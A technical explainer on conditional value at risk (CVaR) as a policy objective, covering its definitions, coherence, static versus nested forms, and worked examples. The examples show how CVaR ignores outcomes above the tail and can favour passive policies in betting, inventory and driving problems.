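# CVaR's indifference to outcomes outside the tail, and mean–CVaR objectives

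## CVaR as an objective for choosing a policy

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) scores an uncertain undertaking by the average of its worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%. It comes from finance, where it is also called Expected Shortfall (ES). *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, by Majumdar and Pavone, recounts that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international guidelines for banks, adopted it in 2014 in place of an older measure of market risk. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards) have since borrowed it as an objective for automated decisions where a rare failure would be catastrophic. CVaR gives no weight to outcomes outside the worst fraction, so a decision-maker who uses it alone can pass up large gains. A good deal of the literature therefore concerns ways to include the ordinary average as well, such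 as a mean–CVaR objective, which is a weighted sum of the two.

### Policies, returns and the case against the mean

In the usual setting, an agent acts in a process that unfolds in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state, chance determines the next state, and the agent collects a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while the most general can use everything that has happened so far. Godbout and Durand (2025) call these general policies history-dependent in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*. An episode is one complete run of the process, and the return R is the total reward the agent collects in it. Many papers discount later rewards by a constant factor per step, but this doesn't change the definitions below.

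The same policy can, by chance, earn different returns in different episodes. Its return distribution gives the possible returns and their probabilities, and the expected return, or mean, is their probability-weighted average. The quantile at level α is the smallest value z for which the probability of a return of z or less is at least α. This quantile, known in finance as the value at risk (VaR), is used here as the threshold η between the tail (the worst fraction α of the distribution) and the body (everything above it).

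Standard reinforcement learning maximises the mean return. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one case of a wider problem, in which the objective can be any of a large class of functions of the return distribution. There are good reasons to choose a different objective from that class, because the policy with the best mean can be one that few people would accept. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an autonomous car that shortens its average journey by accepting a small probability of collision, and a treatment plan that improves the average outcome while harming a minority of patients.

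A policy can be judged by its mean return or, at the other extreme, by its worst outcome. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose only goal is never to crash would stay in the garage. CVaR lies between these extremes. At α = 1 it averages over the whole distribution, so it equals the mean; as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible return.

### Three definitions of the same number

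Suppose a policy earns −100 with probability 2%, −20 with probability 8%, and +50 with probability 90%. Its mean is 41.4. At α = 5%, the CVaR threshold η is −20, because the cumulative probability is 2% at −100 and 10% at −20.

The most direct definition takes CVaR as the average of all the quantiles at levels below α:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_β(R) dβ,

where q_β(R) is the quantile at level β. For the example policy the quantile is −100 at every level up to 2%, and −20 from there to 5%. The average is therefore (0.02 × −100 + 0.03 × −20) / 0.05 = −52.

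A second definition comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, and most algorithms for CVaR rest on it. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked with losses; for returns, the formula reads

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − E[(η − R)₊] / α },

where E denotes the mean, and (η − R)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of η, or zero if it does not. In this formula η is at first a free number. Raising it by one unit adds one to the first term, but it also raises the expected shortfall below η by the probability that R is less than η. The net gain is 1 − P(R < η)/α, which is positive as long as less than α of the probability lies below η and negative once more than α does. The maximum is therefore at the α-quantile. In the example, η = −50 gives −50 − (0.02 × 50)/0.05 = −70, and η = 0 gives −72. The best choice, η = −20, gives −20 − (0.02 × 80)/0.05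 = −52, as before.

This form is practical because the maximisation also yields the quantile, so nobody needs to know it beforehand, and sampled outcomes are enough to estimate the expectation. Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that one can optimise the decision and the threshold together in a single problem. For a fixed η, only the mean of a transformed return depends on the policy, and the standard methods already maximise means.

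In the third definition, an adversary distorts the probabilities to make the expected return as low as possible. The adversary can multiply the probability of each outcome by any factor between 0 and 1/α (20 at α = 5%), provided that the new probabilities sum to one. CVaR is the lowest expected return the adversary can achieve. To reach it, the adversary applies the full factor 1/α to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities sum to one.

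| Return | Probability | Part that falls in the 5% tail | Adversary's factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 2% | 2 points | 20 | 40% |
| −20 | 8% | 3 points | 7.5 | 60% |
| +50 | 90% | none | 0 | 0% |

The new mean is 0.4 × −100 + 0.6 × −20 = −52. The two values agree because the adversary runs out of probability to assign exactly when the outcomes so far account for α of the original distribution. Godbout and Durand describe 1/α as a budget for perturbation. On this reading, maximising CVaR guards against a model in which the probability of bad outcomes is too low by a factor of up to 1/α.

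### Splitting an atom

In the example, the value −20 has probability 8%, but only three of those percentage points belong to the tail. A value with positive probability is called an atom, and the definitions above split its probability where necessary. Many papers instead describe CVaR as the average return given that the return is at or below the quantile; Muni and colleagues introduce it this way. The two descriptions agree for continuous distributions but not for the example policy. The average of all returns at or below −20 is −36, because it includes the entire atom, while the average of returns strictly below −20 is −100, because it excludes the atom. The correct value is −52.

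Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended their threshold formula to distributions with atoms, which their earlier paper had excluded. This matters in practice because any distribution built from a finite set of scenarios or sampled episodes consists entirely of atoms. They also showed that CVaR is a weighted average of the quantile and the mean of the outcomes strictly beyond it. Here the weights are 60% on the quantile, −20, and 40% on the mean beyond it, −100.

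Splitting also keeps the score stable when α changes. When α rises from 2% to 2.1%, the quantile of the example policy jumps from −100 to −20, but CVaR moves only from −100 to about −96. CVaR is also straightforward to estimate by sorting a large sample and averaging the worst fraction α of it. With 1,000 episodes and α = 5%, one averages the worst 50. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that this average converges to CVaR as the sample grows.

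### Coherence

The main theoretical argument for CVaR is that it is "coherent". *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) introduced the term for risk measures with four desirable properties, and *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) restated the properties for scores in which higher is better. Monotonicity requires that a policy score at least as high as another if its return is at least as high in every outcome. Translation invariance requires that adding a fixed amount to every return raise the score by that amount. Positive homogeneity requires that multiplying every return by a non-negative number multiply the score by the same number, so changing units doesn't change any ranking. Superadditivity requires that two activities together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores, since one may do well when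 the other does badly.

Monotonicity ensures that a policy that is never worse than another does not score lower, but it allows the two to tie even when the first is sometimes much better.

The quantile lacks one coherence property, superadditivity, and so does the conditional average that includes the whole atom at the quantile. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose that each loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise returns 0, and let α be 5%. For one bond alone the quantile is 0, so the conditional average covers every outcome and comes to −4. For the pair, the probability of losing 100 is 8%, so the quantile and the conditional average are both −100. That is more than ten times as bad as −8, the sum for the separate bonds, although each bond is as likely to default as before. CVaR gives −80 for each bond and −100 for the pair, which is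 better than the sum of −160. Acerbi and Tasche, and Rockafellar and Uryasev in their 2002 paper, prove that CVaR, which splits the atom, is coherent for every distribution.

### Static and nested CVaR

A policy acts over many steps, so CVaR can be applied once, to the return of the whole episode (static CVaR), or at every step (nested CVaR). To compute nested CVaR, one works backwards from the end, replacing the uncertain future with its CVaR, then taking the CVaR of the result one step earlier, and so on to the start.

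Static and nested CVaR can differ widely. Suppose an episode consists of two independent jobs, each of which loses 100 with probability 5% and otherwise returns 0. At α = 5%, the static CVaR is −105, because most of the worst 5% of episodes contain one loss and a few contain two. The nested CVaR is −200, a return that occurs in only one episode out of 400. Muni and colleagues note that nested objectives often lead to overly conservative behaviour and are harder to interpret, because their value need not correspond to any tail of the overall return distribution.

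Nested CVaR is not always more cautious than static CVaR, as an example in the 2002 paper by Artzner and colleagues shows. A gamble pays 10, 2.5 or 0 after two periods, and α is 1%. The first move is equally likely to be up or down. After a move up, the gamble pays 0 with probability 0.6% and 2.5 with probability 2%. After a move down, it pays 0 with probability 0.9%. Otherwise it pays 10. The CVaR of the gamble is 1 after either move, so its nested CVaR at the start is also 1. Its static CVaR at the start is lower, at 0.625, because the worst 1% of all outcomes consists of 0.75 percentage points at 0 and 0.25 at 2.5.

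The example also shows the main difficulty with static CVaR. An agent that can choose between this gamble and a certain payment of 0.8 will take the payment if it decides at the start, since 0.8 is more than 0.625. If it decides one step later, it will choose the gamble, whichever way the first move went. This is called time inconsistency. The best policy for static CVaR may also depend on the history as well as the current state, because whether a loss of 20 would bring the episode into the tail depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. As Muni and colleagues explain, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that adding one number to the state is enough, a running total of past rewards measured against the threshold.

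Static CVaR is still the more natural objective for someone who cares about how an episode turns out, and most work that combines CVaR with the mean uses it. From here on, "CVaR" means static CVaR unless stated otherwise.

### Returns and costs

Outcomes are returns throughout, so higher is better, the tail is on the left, and a good policy has a high CVaR. Many papers use costs instead. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022), for example, defines CVaR as the mean total cost in the worst fraction α of runs, so its tail is on the right, its agent minimises CVaR, and its adversary tries to raise the expected cost. Treating each cost as a negative return converts between the two conventions. The example policy's CVaR of −52 becomes 52 in terms of cost. Minimising the CVaR of cost is the same as maximising the CVaR of return, and an upper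 limit on the CVaR of cost becomes a lower limit on the CVaR of return. Superadditivity becomes subadditivity, which is how most of the finance literature states the property.

The definition of the level also varies between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in both papers, use a confidence level such as 0.95, which corresponds to α = 5% here. In the 1999 paper they write this level as β and use α for the threshold. Rigter and colleagues also speak of a confidence level, but mean the tail fraction itself. Acerbi and Tasche start from profits, as here, but reverse the sign at the end, so their Expected Shortfall is normally positive, and larger values are worse.

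## Indifference to everything above the quantile

Suppose a machine breaks down in 5% of episodes whatever its operator does, and an episode with a breakdown returns −100. The other episodes return 0 under policy A and 50 under policy B. B is never worse than A and is better in 19 episodes out of 20, and its mean return is 42.5, compared with −5 for A. At α = 5%, the tail contains only breakdowns, so both policies have a CVaR of −100 and maximising CVaR alone does not favour B over A.

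### Tail risk measures

Liu and Wang (2020), in *A Theory for Measures of Tail Risk*, defined the class of measures that have this property. Their definition concerns losses, but it carries over directly to returns. Take a return distribution, remove everything above the α-quantile (splitting the atom there if necessary), and divide the remaining probabilities by α so that they sum to one. The result is the tail distribution. If F(x) is the probability of a return of x or less, the tail distribution assigns to the same event the probability

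F_tail(x) = min{ F(x)/α, 1 }.

A score is a tail risk measure at level α if it is the same for any two policies with the same tail distribution. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024) restate this definition in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* and add that two tail distributions are the same if and only if the original distributions agree beyond the quantile.

CVaR is the mean of the tail distribution, and the quantile (the value at risk) is the best return in it, so both are tail risk measures. The mean of the whole distribution is not one, since A and B have the same tail distribution but different means. Liu and Wang show that every tail risk measure comes from applying some ordinary measure to the tail distribution. For CVaR at 5%, that measure is the mean, applied to the worst 5% of the distribution.

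The tie between A and B doesn't depend on their having only two possible returns. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) gives an example in which returns follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At α = 5%, the threshold is about −1.64 and CVaR is about −2.06. Adding any positive amount to every return above the threshold leaves both unchanged. If the amount is 1,000, the mean rises to 950.

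### Monotone, but not strictly monotone

CVaR is monotone, like every coherent measure, so B can't score lower than A. Strict monotonicity is a stronger requirement: a policy must score higher than another if it is never worse and has a positive probability of being better. CVaR does not meet this requirement at any α below 1.

Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018), in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, trace the failure to the adversary in the worst-case definition of a coherent measure. They prove that a coherent measure is strictly monotone exactly when the adversary's optimal weights are always positive on every outcome. CVaR's adversary puts zero weight on outcomes outside the tail. If returns rise only there, the adversary can keep the same weights and get the same expected return, so the score can't go up. If the weights were positive everywhere, any improvement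 would raise the lowest expected return the adversary can reach. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) expresses the same fact as a weight on each quantile of the return, which for CVaR is 1/α up to level α and zero above it.

*Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (2026) uses "strictly monotone" in a weaker sense, which requires a measure to separate two prospects only if one is better than the other with probability one. CVaR is strictly monotone in that sense, because improving every outcome also improves the tail. This section uses the stronger sense.

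Other cautious measures can have the same problem. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti study the entropic value at risk, which uses an exponential average of losses over the whole distribution and is always at least as severe as CVaR. It separates the two normal examples but not A and B. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti also prove that a measure cannot be strictly monotone if it never scores a policy above its quantile. For example, policy A's 5% quantile is −100, so such a measure can give it at most −100. Monotonicity rules out a lower score, because A is never worse than a certain loss of 100, which scores −100. The same reasoning applies to B, so all such measures, including CVaR, give both policies the same score as a certain loss of 100.

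### Consistency with stochastic dominance

Saying that B is never worse than A assumes that the two policies face the same chance events, but they usually don't, because different actions lead to different states. Stochastic dominance avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions. One distribution dominates another in the first degree if, for every target, its return is no more likely to be at or below the target. It dominates in the second degree if, for every target, the average amount by which its return falls short of the target is no larger. B dominates A in both degrees. Anyone who is risk-averse and prefers higher returns will accept a ranking by second-degree dominance. *Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty and an Order Constraint* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2021) defines monotonicity by first-degree dominance.

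Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002) proved in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* that one policy second-degree dominates another exactly when its CVaR is at least as high at every level α. CVaR at a single level is therefore only weakly consistent with dominance, because the dominating policy never has the lower CVaR but may have the same one.

| Level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
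|---|---|---|
| 2% | −100 | −100 |
| 5% | −100 | −100 |
| 10% | −50 | −25 |
| 20% | −25 | +12.5 |
| 100% (the mean) | −5 | +42.5 |

If only one policy maximises CVaR, no other available policy can dominate it, since a dominating policy would have to maximise CVaR too. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński attach the same uniqueness condition to their models that combine CVaR with the mean. When several policies tie for the maximum, some may be as wasteful as A.

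Raising α above 5% would separate A from B, but it would leave ties between policies with a more frequent disaster. Mansini, Ogryczak and Speranza (2007), in *Conditional value at risk and related linear programming models for portfolio optimization*, call a single CVaR criterion "in some manner crude" for this kind of reason and use several levels together. A score based on Gini's mean difference extends this approach to CVaR at every level, and it equals the expected value of the worse of two independent episodes. The score is −9.75 for A and about 35.4 for B, and it is always higher for a strictly dominating policy. However, its linear program needs about T² variables for T scenarios, whereas CVaR's needs about T.

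### A utility function that is flat above the threshold

The threshold formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev shows the indifference in another way. The shortfall (η − R)₊ equals η − min(R, η), so the formula becomes

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { E[min(R, η)]/α − η(1 − α)/α }.

For a fixed η, the second term is constant, so maximising the expression means maximising the expected value of min(R, η). This is an expected utility whose utility function rises one for one with the return up to η and is flat above it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, describe an equivalent form in which the agent minimises its expected shortfall below a fixed threshold.

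For A and B, exactly 5% of the probability lies at −100, so every η between −100 and 0 attains the maximum for both policies. With η = 0, the cap turns B's +50 into 0, which makes the capped returns of the two policies identical. Their expected value is −5, so both policies have a CVaR of −5/0.05 = −100.

The cap depends on the policy because the best η does, whereas an ordinary utility function is a fixed feature of the decision-maker's tastes. A return of 10 may lie in the flat region for one policy and in the sloping region for another.

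Below η the utility is a straight line, so CVaR is also indifferent to how losses are spread within the tail. A policy that returns −200 with probability 2.5% and 0 otherwise has a CVaR of −100, the same as A. Liu and Wang remark that Expected Shortfall, as an average, does not capture the variability or shape of the tail. This indifference differs from the one between A and B, and including the mean doesn't remove it, because A and this policy both have a mean of −5.

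### Value at risk and the worst case

Value at risk and the worst possible return also stay the same when the body improves, but each leaves out something that CVaR includes. Two further policies show the differences at α = 5%.

| Policy | Mean | Value at risk | CVaR | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: −100 with probability 5%, else 0 | −5 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| B: −100 with probability 5%, else +50 | 42.5 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
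| −1,000 with probability 4%, −100 with probability 1%, else +50 | 6.5 | −100 | −820 | −1,000 |
| −100 with probability 0.1%, else 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −2 | −100 |

The third policy has the same value at risk as B, although most of its tail is ten times as bad. Value at risk marks where the tail begins, but does not measure the outcomes beyond that point. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that value at risk is consistent with first-degree dominance but can contradict second-degree dominance.

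The worst return has the opposite weakness because it ignores probability. It ties the fourth policy with A, although the fourth policy's loss is fifty times rarer. Like CVaR, it ties A with B. *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* makes the corresponding point about robust optimisation, which chooses the decision with the best worst case. That decision may not be Pareto optimal, meaning that another may do at least as well in every scenario and better in some.

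### Where ties come from

Exact ties for the best CVaR have several ordinary causes in practice. They would be rare if returns varied continuously and every decision affected the tail.

One is an unavoidable disaster, like the breakdown in the example. When its probability is at least α and its return is the same under every policy, no policy can have a CVaR above that return, and every policy that avoids anything worse is optimal. If the breakdown had a probability of 4%, the tail would also include one percentage point of ordinary episodes, and CVaR would be −80 for A and −70 for B. This breaks the tie, but the other 95% of the distribution still has no effect on CVaR.

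A cap on losses has a similar effect. An investor who cannot lose more than the stake, or a player whose game ends when the money runs out, has a positive probability of getting the lowest possible return. Suppose one venture ends in ruin with probability 5% and another with probability 60%, and ruin costs 100 in both. At α = 5%, both ventures have a CVaR of −100 despite the large difference in the probability of ruin, because any probability of ruin beyond 5% falls outside the tail.

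Ties also arise when returns can take only a few values. Luo and colleagues describe a maze in which each step gives a reward of -1 and the agent earns a positive reward for reaching the goal. Apart from the effect of one square with a random reward, all episodes in which the agent fails to reach the goal have the same low return. If two policies each fail in more than 5% of episodes, their CVaRs at 5% are equal, even if one reaches the goal much more often. (When all returns in the tail are equal, the gradient of CVaR also vanishes, which is a separate problem for learning.) Finally, a tie can arise partway through an episode, once the agent has done well enough that nothing it does next could bring the return into the tail.

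Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace (2018), in *Problem-driven scenario generation*, use this indifference to reduce the number of scenarios in a decision problem. They define the problem's risk region as the set of scenarios that fall in the tail for at least one permitted decision. Under a mild condition, all the scenarios outside this region can be merged into a single point without changing the CVaR of any decision. Their algorithm draws random scenarios until it has enough inside the region, then replaces the rest with a single scenario. In tests on portfolio selection, this gave better and more stable solutions than ordinary sampling.

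### Near-ties in finite samples

A learning program usually has to estimate CVaR from sampled episodes. With 400 episodes and α = 5%, the estimate is the average of the worst 20, and the exact values of the other 380 have no effect as long as they stay out of the worst 20. Luo and colleagues note that the standard policy-gradient method for CVaR, which adjusts a policy step by step in the direction that raises its estimated score, discards the share 1 − α of its episodes. Fairbrother and colleagues similarly criticize standard methods of generating scenarios, which spread them across the whole distribution and need a great many to represent the tail well.

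Sampling noise in the tail can therefore outweigh a large and obvious difference in the body. Suppose a program samples 400 episodes of A and, independently, 400 of B. The expected number of breakdowns is 20 for each, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If A has 18 breakdowns, its worst 20 episodes consist of 18 returns of −100 and two of 0, and its estimated CVaR is −90. If B has 22, its estimate is −100, and the program ranks A above B.

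By the binomial distribution, A has the higher CVaR estimate in about 32% of such comparisons, B in about 39%, and the two tie in the other 29%. B's higher mean would be clear from the average returns in the same samples, which are about −5 for A and 42.5 for B, with standard errors below 2. More episodes would reduce the errors in the CVaR estimates but would not make the program favour B reliably, because the true CVaRs are equal.

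### The defence from capital rules

In banking, where CVaR became an official measure, this indifference is deliberate. A bank's capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital, and Fissler and colleagues describe value at risk and Expected Shortfall as standard measures for setting it in the Basel rules for banks and in Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers. Capital that covers the average loss in the tail also covers every loss in the body, because losses in the body are smaller. Profits in the body don't matter to creditors, because the bank owes them a fixed sum. Liu and Wang describe the attitude behind tail risk measures as "we do not care about how much profit it makes in a good day".

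Even here the fit is imperfect. Liu and Wang point out that Expected Shortfall is not surplus-invariant, meaning that profits can affect it. The tail is defined by rank, so the worst 5% of outcomes may include some profitable ones. A position that loses 100 with probability 2% and otherwise breaks even has a CVaR of −40 at α = 5%. If it otherwise gains 50, its CVaR is −10, although the losses creditors might have to bear are the same.

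The argument also depends on a division of labour. A regulator decides how much capital a bank must hold against a position, and the bank's owners, who collect the profits, decide which positions to take. Creditors are indifferent between A and B and owners prefer B, so the bank chooses B. When an engineer makes CVaR the sole objective of a learning program, the objective is still indifferent between A and B, but there are no owners to choose B. The defence works better for a safety inspector who must approve or reject a machine that somebody else designed to be useful.

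Fairbrother and colleagues give another reason to concentrate on the tail. The average suits a decision applied many times, because individual large losses don't matter in the long term. It is less suitable for a decision applied once or a few times, when a large loss could mean bankruptcy. This justifies giving the tail more weight than its probability alone would, but not ignoring the body, since the investor who could go bankrupt in a bad year also collects the profit in a good year.

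## Passivity: when doing nothing has the best CVaR

Suppose an operator can leave a machine switched off, which always returns 0 (policy C), or run it, which returns −1 with probability 5% and +50 otherwise (policy D). The mean return is 0 for C and 47.45 for D. At α = 5%, D's tail contains only returns of −1, so its CVaR is −1, while C's is 0. An operator who maximises CVaR therefore leaves the machine off. C is a passive policy, meaning that it takes little or no action because acting would lower the CVaR.

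Breaking ties by the mean would select B over A, but it does not help with C and D, because C's CVaR is strictly higher. C's CVaR would still be higher if D's usual return were 50 million. The worst outcome under D is a loss of 1, so the operator is not avoiding a disaster by choosing C.

The choice is also sensitive to the loss probability and to α. If D's loss had a probability of 4.9%, the tail would include 0.1 percentage points of probability from the +50 outcome, and D's CVaR would be (−0.049 + 0.05)/0.05 = 0.02, slightly above C's. With the original probabilities but α = 10%, D's CVaR is 24.5.

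### Scaling a gamble up or down

Many decisions concern the size of an activity, such as how much to invest or how large a bet to place. Suppose that the return is R = s + xZ, where s is a safe amount, Z is the uncertain return on one unit of the activity, and x ≥ 0 is the number of units. In the threshold formula, write η as s + xζ. The shortfall of R below η is then x times the shortfall of Z below ζ, so

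CVaR_α(s + xZ) = max over ζ of { s + xζ − x E[(ζ − Z)₊]/α } = s + x CVaR_α(Z).

The same result follows from translation invariance and positive homogeneity, which make CVaR a linear function of x with slope CVaR_α(Z). If the slope is negative, the best x is zero, and if it is positive, the best x is the largest available. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore avoids any activity that loses money on average in its worst fraction α of outcomes, however large its mean.

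Consider a gamble that loses an amount l with probability p and gains g otherwise. If p is at least α, the tail contains only losses, and no gain is large enough to make the gamble better than doing nothing. If p is below α, the gain must exceed l × p/(α − p). At α = 5%, the gain must be more than a quarter of the loss if the loss has probability 1%, and more than four times the loss if it has probability 4%. For a normally distributed gamble at the same α, the mean must exceed about 2.06 standard deviations. An investment that beats the safe rate by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, has a CVaR of about −26 points relative to the safe rate, so the agent keeps all its money in the safe asset.

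An agent that maximises the expected value of a smooth, increasing utility function accepts a small enough stake in any gamble with a positive mean, because the function is nearly a straight line over a small range. An agent that optimises CVaR and rejects a gamble at one stake rejects it at every stake, because shrinking the stake shrinks the gamble's CVaR in the same proportion and leaves its sign unchanged.

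### A betting game

Rigter and colleagues tested this on a game adapted from Bäuerle and Ott. A player starts with 5 units of money and can bet up to 5 units at each of ten stages. The player wins an amount equal to the stake with probability 70%, wins ten times the stake with probability 5%, and loses the stake with probability 25%. The player's money cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100.

The mean gain per unit staked is 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.95, so a bet almost doubles the stake on average. But at α = 2%, the tail of a single bet contains only losses, so its CVaR is −1 per unit staked. The CVaR of a single bet is positive only when α is above 50%.

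In the full game at α = 2%, Rigter and colleagues found that the policy with the best CVaR never bets and always ends with 5. The policy with the best mean ended with about 42 on average over 20,000 simulated games, but with nothing in the worst 2% of games. Their method, which uses the mean to choose among policies with the best CVaR, also never bets at this level. It therefore keeps 5 units in the worst games but gives up about 37 on average.

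The scaling argument covers a single bet, but in the game a player can bet again after a loss and may recover. At α = 20%, the best CVaR policy does bet, although a single bet still has a CVaR of −1 per unit. More stages give more chances to recover. Suppose the game had no limit on stages, and the player bet one unit at a time until reaching 6 or losing everything. By the standard gambler's ruin formula, the probability of losing everything would be below 0.3%. The worst 2% of games would then end with more than 5.1 on average, which is better than never betting. So at α = 2%, the player is passive partly because the game is short.

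Extra stages do not help under nested CVaR. At the last stage, the worst 2% of outcomes of any bet are losses, so the player does not bet. The same reasoning then applies at each earlier stage. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) shows a similar contrast in a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, where heading for the goal is riskier than quitting. At α = 0.18, an agent that maximises static CVaR heads for the goal from every state, while one that maximises nested CVaR quits at the start. A third agent, which recomputes the CVaR of its remaining return at every state, sets out for the goal but gives up when things go badly.

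### All or nothing among a few banks

A linearity like the one in the scaling argument also appears when an agent must divide a fixed sum between several risks. Baule's *Counterparty risk allocation* studies how a firm should spread its cash over a few banks that might default, if it only wants to minimise Expected Shortfall. With two banks, it should either put everything in one bank or split the money equally. Other divisions, such as 70–30, are never the unique best choice.

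Suppose a firm splits a deposit of 100 between two banks. Bank 1 defaults with probability 1%, bank 2 defaults with probability 3%, and they never default together. Let x be the share in bank 1. When x is above one half, a default by bank 1 is always worse than a default by bank 2. Because the order of the outcomes stays the same, CVaR is a linear function of x and is best at an end of that range. The same holds below one half, with the order of the two defaults reversed. Therefore, only 0, one half and 1 need to be compared.

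| Level α | CVaR, all in bank 1 | CVaR, equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −100 | −50 |
| 2% | −50 | −50 |
| 5% | −20 | −40 |

The best allocation jumps from an equal split to a single bank as α passes 2%. Baule shows that such jumps occur generally with discrete losses, and that the best allocation need not move in one direction as the confidence level rises. He calls the results "economically odd", and they lead him to doubt that spectral risk measures (weighted averages of the quantiles with the most weight on the worst) belong in an objective for economic decisions. A weighted sum of the mean and CVaR is also a spectral measure, so adding the mean does not by itself remove all-or-nothing choices.

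Baule's problem seems odd partly because people expect a risk measure to reward diversification, and here it does so only in large jumps. Maximising the mean also leads to all-or-nothing choices, but few people find that surprising, because the mean doesn't measure risk.

### What inaction scores

In all these examples, inaction has a safe return. For C and D, that return is 0, but the comparison changes if only the idle machine incurs a cost. A cost that both policies incur, such as rent for the building, lowers both CVaRs equally and doesn't affect the choice. But if an idle machine incurred a penalty of 2 that a running one avoided, C's CVaR would be −2, and an operator maximising CVaR would run the machine.

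In the newsvendor problem, a well-studied case from inventory control, a seller orders stock before knowing the demand, earns a margin b on each unit sold, and loses h on each unit left over. The order that maximises mean profit is the demand quantile at level b/(b + h). The order that maximises the CVaR of profit is the quantile at level αb/(b + h), a result derived by Gotoh and Takano in 2007 and also given in *Beyond Expected Profit* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026). At α = 5%, this level is one-twentieth of the one that maximises mean profit.

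The formula comes from comparing the expected gain and loss on the last unit ordered. Profit never falls as demand rises, so the tail consists of the lowest fraction α of demands. Let F(x) be the probability that demand is x or less. Within the tail, the last unit of an order of x goes unsold with probability F(x)/α and loses h; otherwise it sells and earns b. The expected gain and loss are equal when F(x) = αb/(b + h).

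Suppose the margin is 3, the loss on an unsold unit is 1, and demand is uniform between 0 and 100. A seller who maximises mean profit orders 75 units and earns 112.5 on average. A seller who maximises CVaR at α = 5% orders 3.75 units and earns about 11 on average. If the probability of zero demand were 3.75% or more, the seller using α = 5% would order nothing. As α shrinks, the order approaches the lowest possible demand, which is the amount certain to sell. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) notes that greater risk aversion also always means a smaller order in a CVaR model for sellers who do not know the demand distribution.

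When some sales are certain, though, the policy with the best CVaR still trades. In a ten-stage inventory problem, also from Rigter and colleagues, demand at the first stage is at least 5 units, so a seller can make some profit without risk. At α = 2%, the policy with the best CVaR made about 14 in its worst 2% of runs and about 114 on average. The policy with the best mean averaged 164 but lost about 16 in its worst 2%.

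A seller can also count a missed sale as a cost. The mismatch cost is b for each unit of unmet demand plus h for each unsold unit. It differs from negative profit only by b times the demand, which the seller cannot influence, so the same order minimizes average mismatch cost and maximizes average profit. Besbes and Rieger point out that this equivalence fails under CVaR, because the extra term changes which outcomes fall in the tail. High demand is good for profit, but it produces a large mismatch cost for a seller with little stock. The table gives the best orders for the same margin and loss at α = 5%, for uniform demand and for exponential demand, which is usually modest and occasionally very large.

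| Objective | Uniform demand, 0 to 100 | Exponential demand, mean 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (either version) | 75 | 69 |
| CVaR of profit | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| CVaR of mismatch cost | 75 | 165 |

With exponential demand, the same level of caution leads to almost no stock under one accounting and more than twice the ordinary stock under the other. There are also versions in between. *Newsvendor Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimisation* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) uses a formula from Gotoh and Takano that allows a separate charge for each customer the seller turns away, on top of the lost margin. In the uniform example, a charge of 1 raises the best order from 3.75 to 23, and a charge of 3 raises it to 45.

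Either accounting can be right. A shop that could go bankrupt should count profit, since a missed sale takes no money from it. For a hospital pharmacy, the outcome that matters most is running out, and an objective that counts an empty shelf as zero loss leaves that out.

### Cars and robots that hold back

In robotics, the designer chooses the reward, including the reward for standing still. Rigter and colleagues planned routes across Los Angeles using data from 263 traffic sensors, with journey time in minutes as the cost. A car that never arrives has an infinite cost, so a policy can't avoid risk by staying parked. At α = 2%, the policy with the best CVaR still completed every trip. It averaged 167 minutes overall and 210 in its worst 2% of journeys, compared with 120 and 316 for the policy with the best mean.

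Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) scored waiting differently in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*. They trained simulated cars to cross or merge at intersections where obstacles hide some of the traffic. A car earns 1 for reaching its goal, loses 1 for attempting an action that a separate safety check rejects, and earns 0 on all other steps, so a car that waits forever scores 0, like policy C. Suppose a car must choose once between waiting forever and going, and going triggers the safety check with probability p and otherwise reaches the goal. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the CVaR of going is 1 − 2p/α for p below α. At α = 5%, a car that maximizes CVaR goes only if p is below 2.5%, although going has a positive mean for any p below 50%.

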